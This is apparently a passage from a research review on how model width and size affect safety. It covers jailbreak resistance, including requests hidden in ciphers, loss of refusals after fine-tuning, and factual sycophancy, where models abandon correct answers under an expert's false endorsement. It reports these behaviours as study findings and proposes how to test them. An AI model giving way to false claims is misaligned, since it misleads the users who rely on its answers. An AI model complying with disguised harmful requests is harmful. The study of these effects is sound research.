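The smallest models avoided harmful content at least as well as the largest. Factual reliability improved most between the smallest models and those with a few billion parameters, which helps explain the rise in the overall score. The levelling off is much clearer in Qwen3.5 than in Gemma 3, whose overall score rose by 4.3 points from 1 to 4 billion parameters and by another 5.1 points from 4 to 27 billion.

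General ability can both raise and lower these scores. Larger models know more facts and write better code, which raises their overall scores. Across all the models, the scores for factual reliability and secure code had a correlation of 0.73. But a weak model can seem safe because it can't give a useful answer to a harmful request. For example, some of the jailbreak tests hide the request in a cipher, which a model must decode before it can comply. This may partly explain why the larger Gemma and Llama models resisted jailbreaks less well.

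In Qwen3.5, by contrast, resistance to jailbreaks jumped from 62.8 to 98.6 between 2 and 4 billion parameters. If wider layers caused this by giving refusal more room, we would also expect some improvement in the other families. A difference in safety training is a simpler explanation. Deniz and colleagues treat models in the same family as having the same post-training, but the Llama models in the table come from three separate releases. Developers also often train their small models on the outputs of larger ones.

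Models of the same width can differ greatly in safety scores and in how they represent the same text, depending on how they were trained. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.4 for avoiding harmful content, compared with 96.6 for Meta's own version. This 23-point gap is about twice the largest difference in this score between models of different sizes in the same family in the table. Its accuracy on deliberately altered language tasks fell from 56.9 to 2.6. On 50 of these inputs, its last-layer activations had an average cosine of 0.09 with those of the original model, compared with 0.83 for a version made by another training method.

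### Giving way to false claims

Larger models may also be more honest because they are more certain of the facts. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters for factual sycophancy, which means abandoning a correct answer under social pressure. They used questions with one true and one false answer, and kept only those that a model answered correctly without pressure. They then added statements such as an expert's endorsement of the false answer. That endorsement changed the answer in 55% of cases on average.

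To separate certainty from resistance to pressure, the researchers calculated a truth margin, S₀, which is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. If pressure changes this margin by ΔS, the new margin is

S = S₀ + ΔS

and the model gives way if S is negative. Suppose pressure lowers the margin by 3. A model that starts with a margin of 2 ends at −1 and gives the false answer. One that starts at 5 ends at 2 and keeps the true answer, although the pressure affected it just as much.

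Among instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training, larger ones gave way to pressure less often, mainly because their truth margins were larger. Between the smallest and largest models in each family, the truth margin typically grew by 7.7, while the effect of pressure weakened by only 1.4. Base models showed no clear trend with size in how often they gave way. Their truth margins also grew with size, but only by 2.9, and pressure tended to affect the larger ones slightly more.

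The difference between base and instruction-tuned models suggests that the benefit of size depends on post-training, after which some small models became more sycophantic. If a lack of room were the main cause of sycophancy, we might expect wider base models to give way less often too. The result isn't decisive, because larger base models usually kept a higher margin under pressure, and much of this improvement doesn't show up in the rate of giving way.

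De Marez and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are less sycophantic. One found that they were within model families, another found that larger Llama 2 chat models were easier to influence, and a third found no clear relationship. Ren and colleagues used the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. None of these tests measured how much room a model has for a feature, so an improvement with size could come from better knowledge, better post-training or less interference between features.

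### What a fair test of width would hold fixed

A fair test would start with models that differ in width but have the same number of layers and the same pretraining text. The three largest models of Bethune and colleagues come close. They all have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048, but the larger ones were pretrained on more text, with totals rising from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens.

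The models would then need the same safety training at the same stage. Maini and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on school maths problems, models that had learned safety during pretraining answered only slightly more harmful requests than before. Models that had learned it only during instruction tuning lost much more of it, although all the models had answered few harmful requests before the fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore also match how strongly the models prefer refusing over answering, because two models can both refuse every test request even when one is much closer to answering.

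In the further training, all the models should learn the same skills to the same level. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could make a model look safe because it had learned less. Every model should also get the same shares of safety examples and old data, since even 1% can have a large effect. The work of Graldi and colleagues shows that researchers should also adjust the training so that activations change by a similar amount at every width. Otherwise, wide models could keep their refusals because their features moved less, whether or not they had more room.

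The last requirement is to measure the features themselves. SAE estimates of capacity depend on the dictionary's size, so a better measure is the strength of the harm or refusal signal on harmful requests, divided by the typical interference from the new skills' features. If the features' directions are roughly random and the number and strength of active features stay the same, making a layer four times as wide should double this ratio. Researchers could test this prediction separately for common dangers, rare dangers, and a few rare abilities unrelated to safety.

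Refusals should fail where this ratio is lowest if crowding out is the cause. If wide models keep more refusals at the same ratio, the reason is something other than room.
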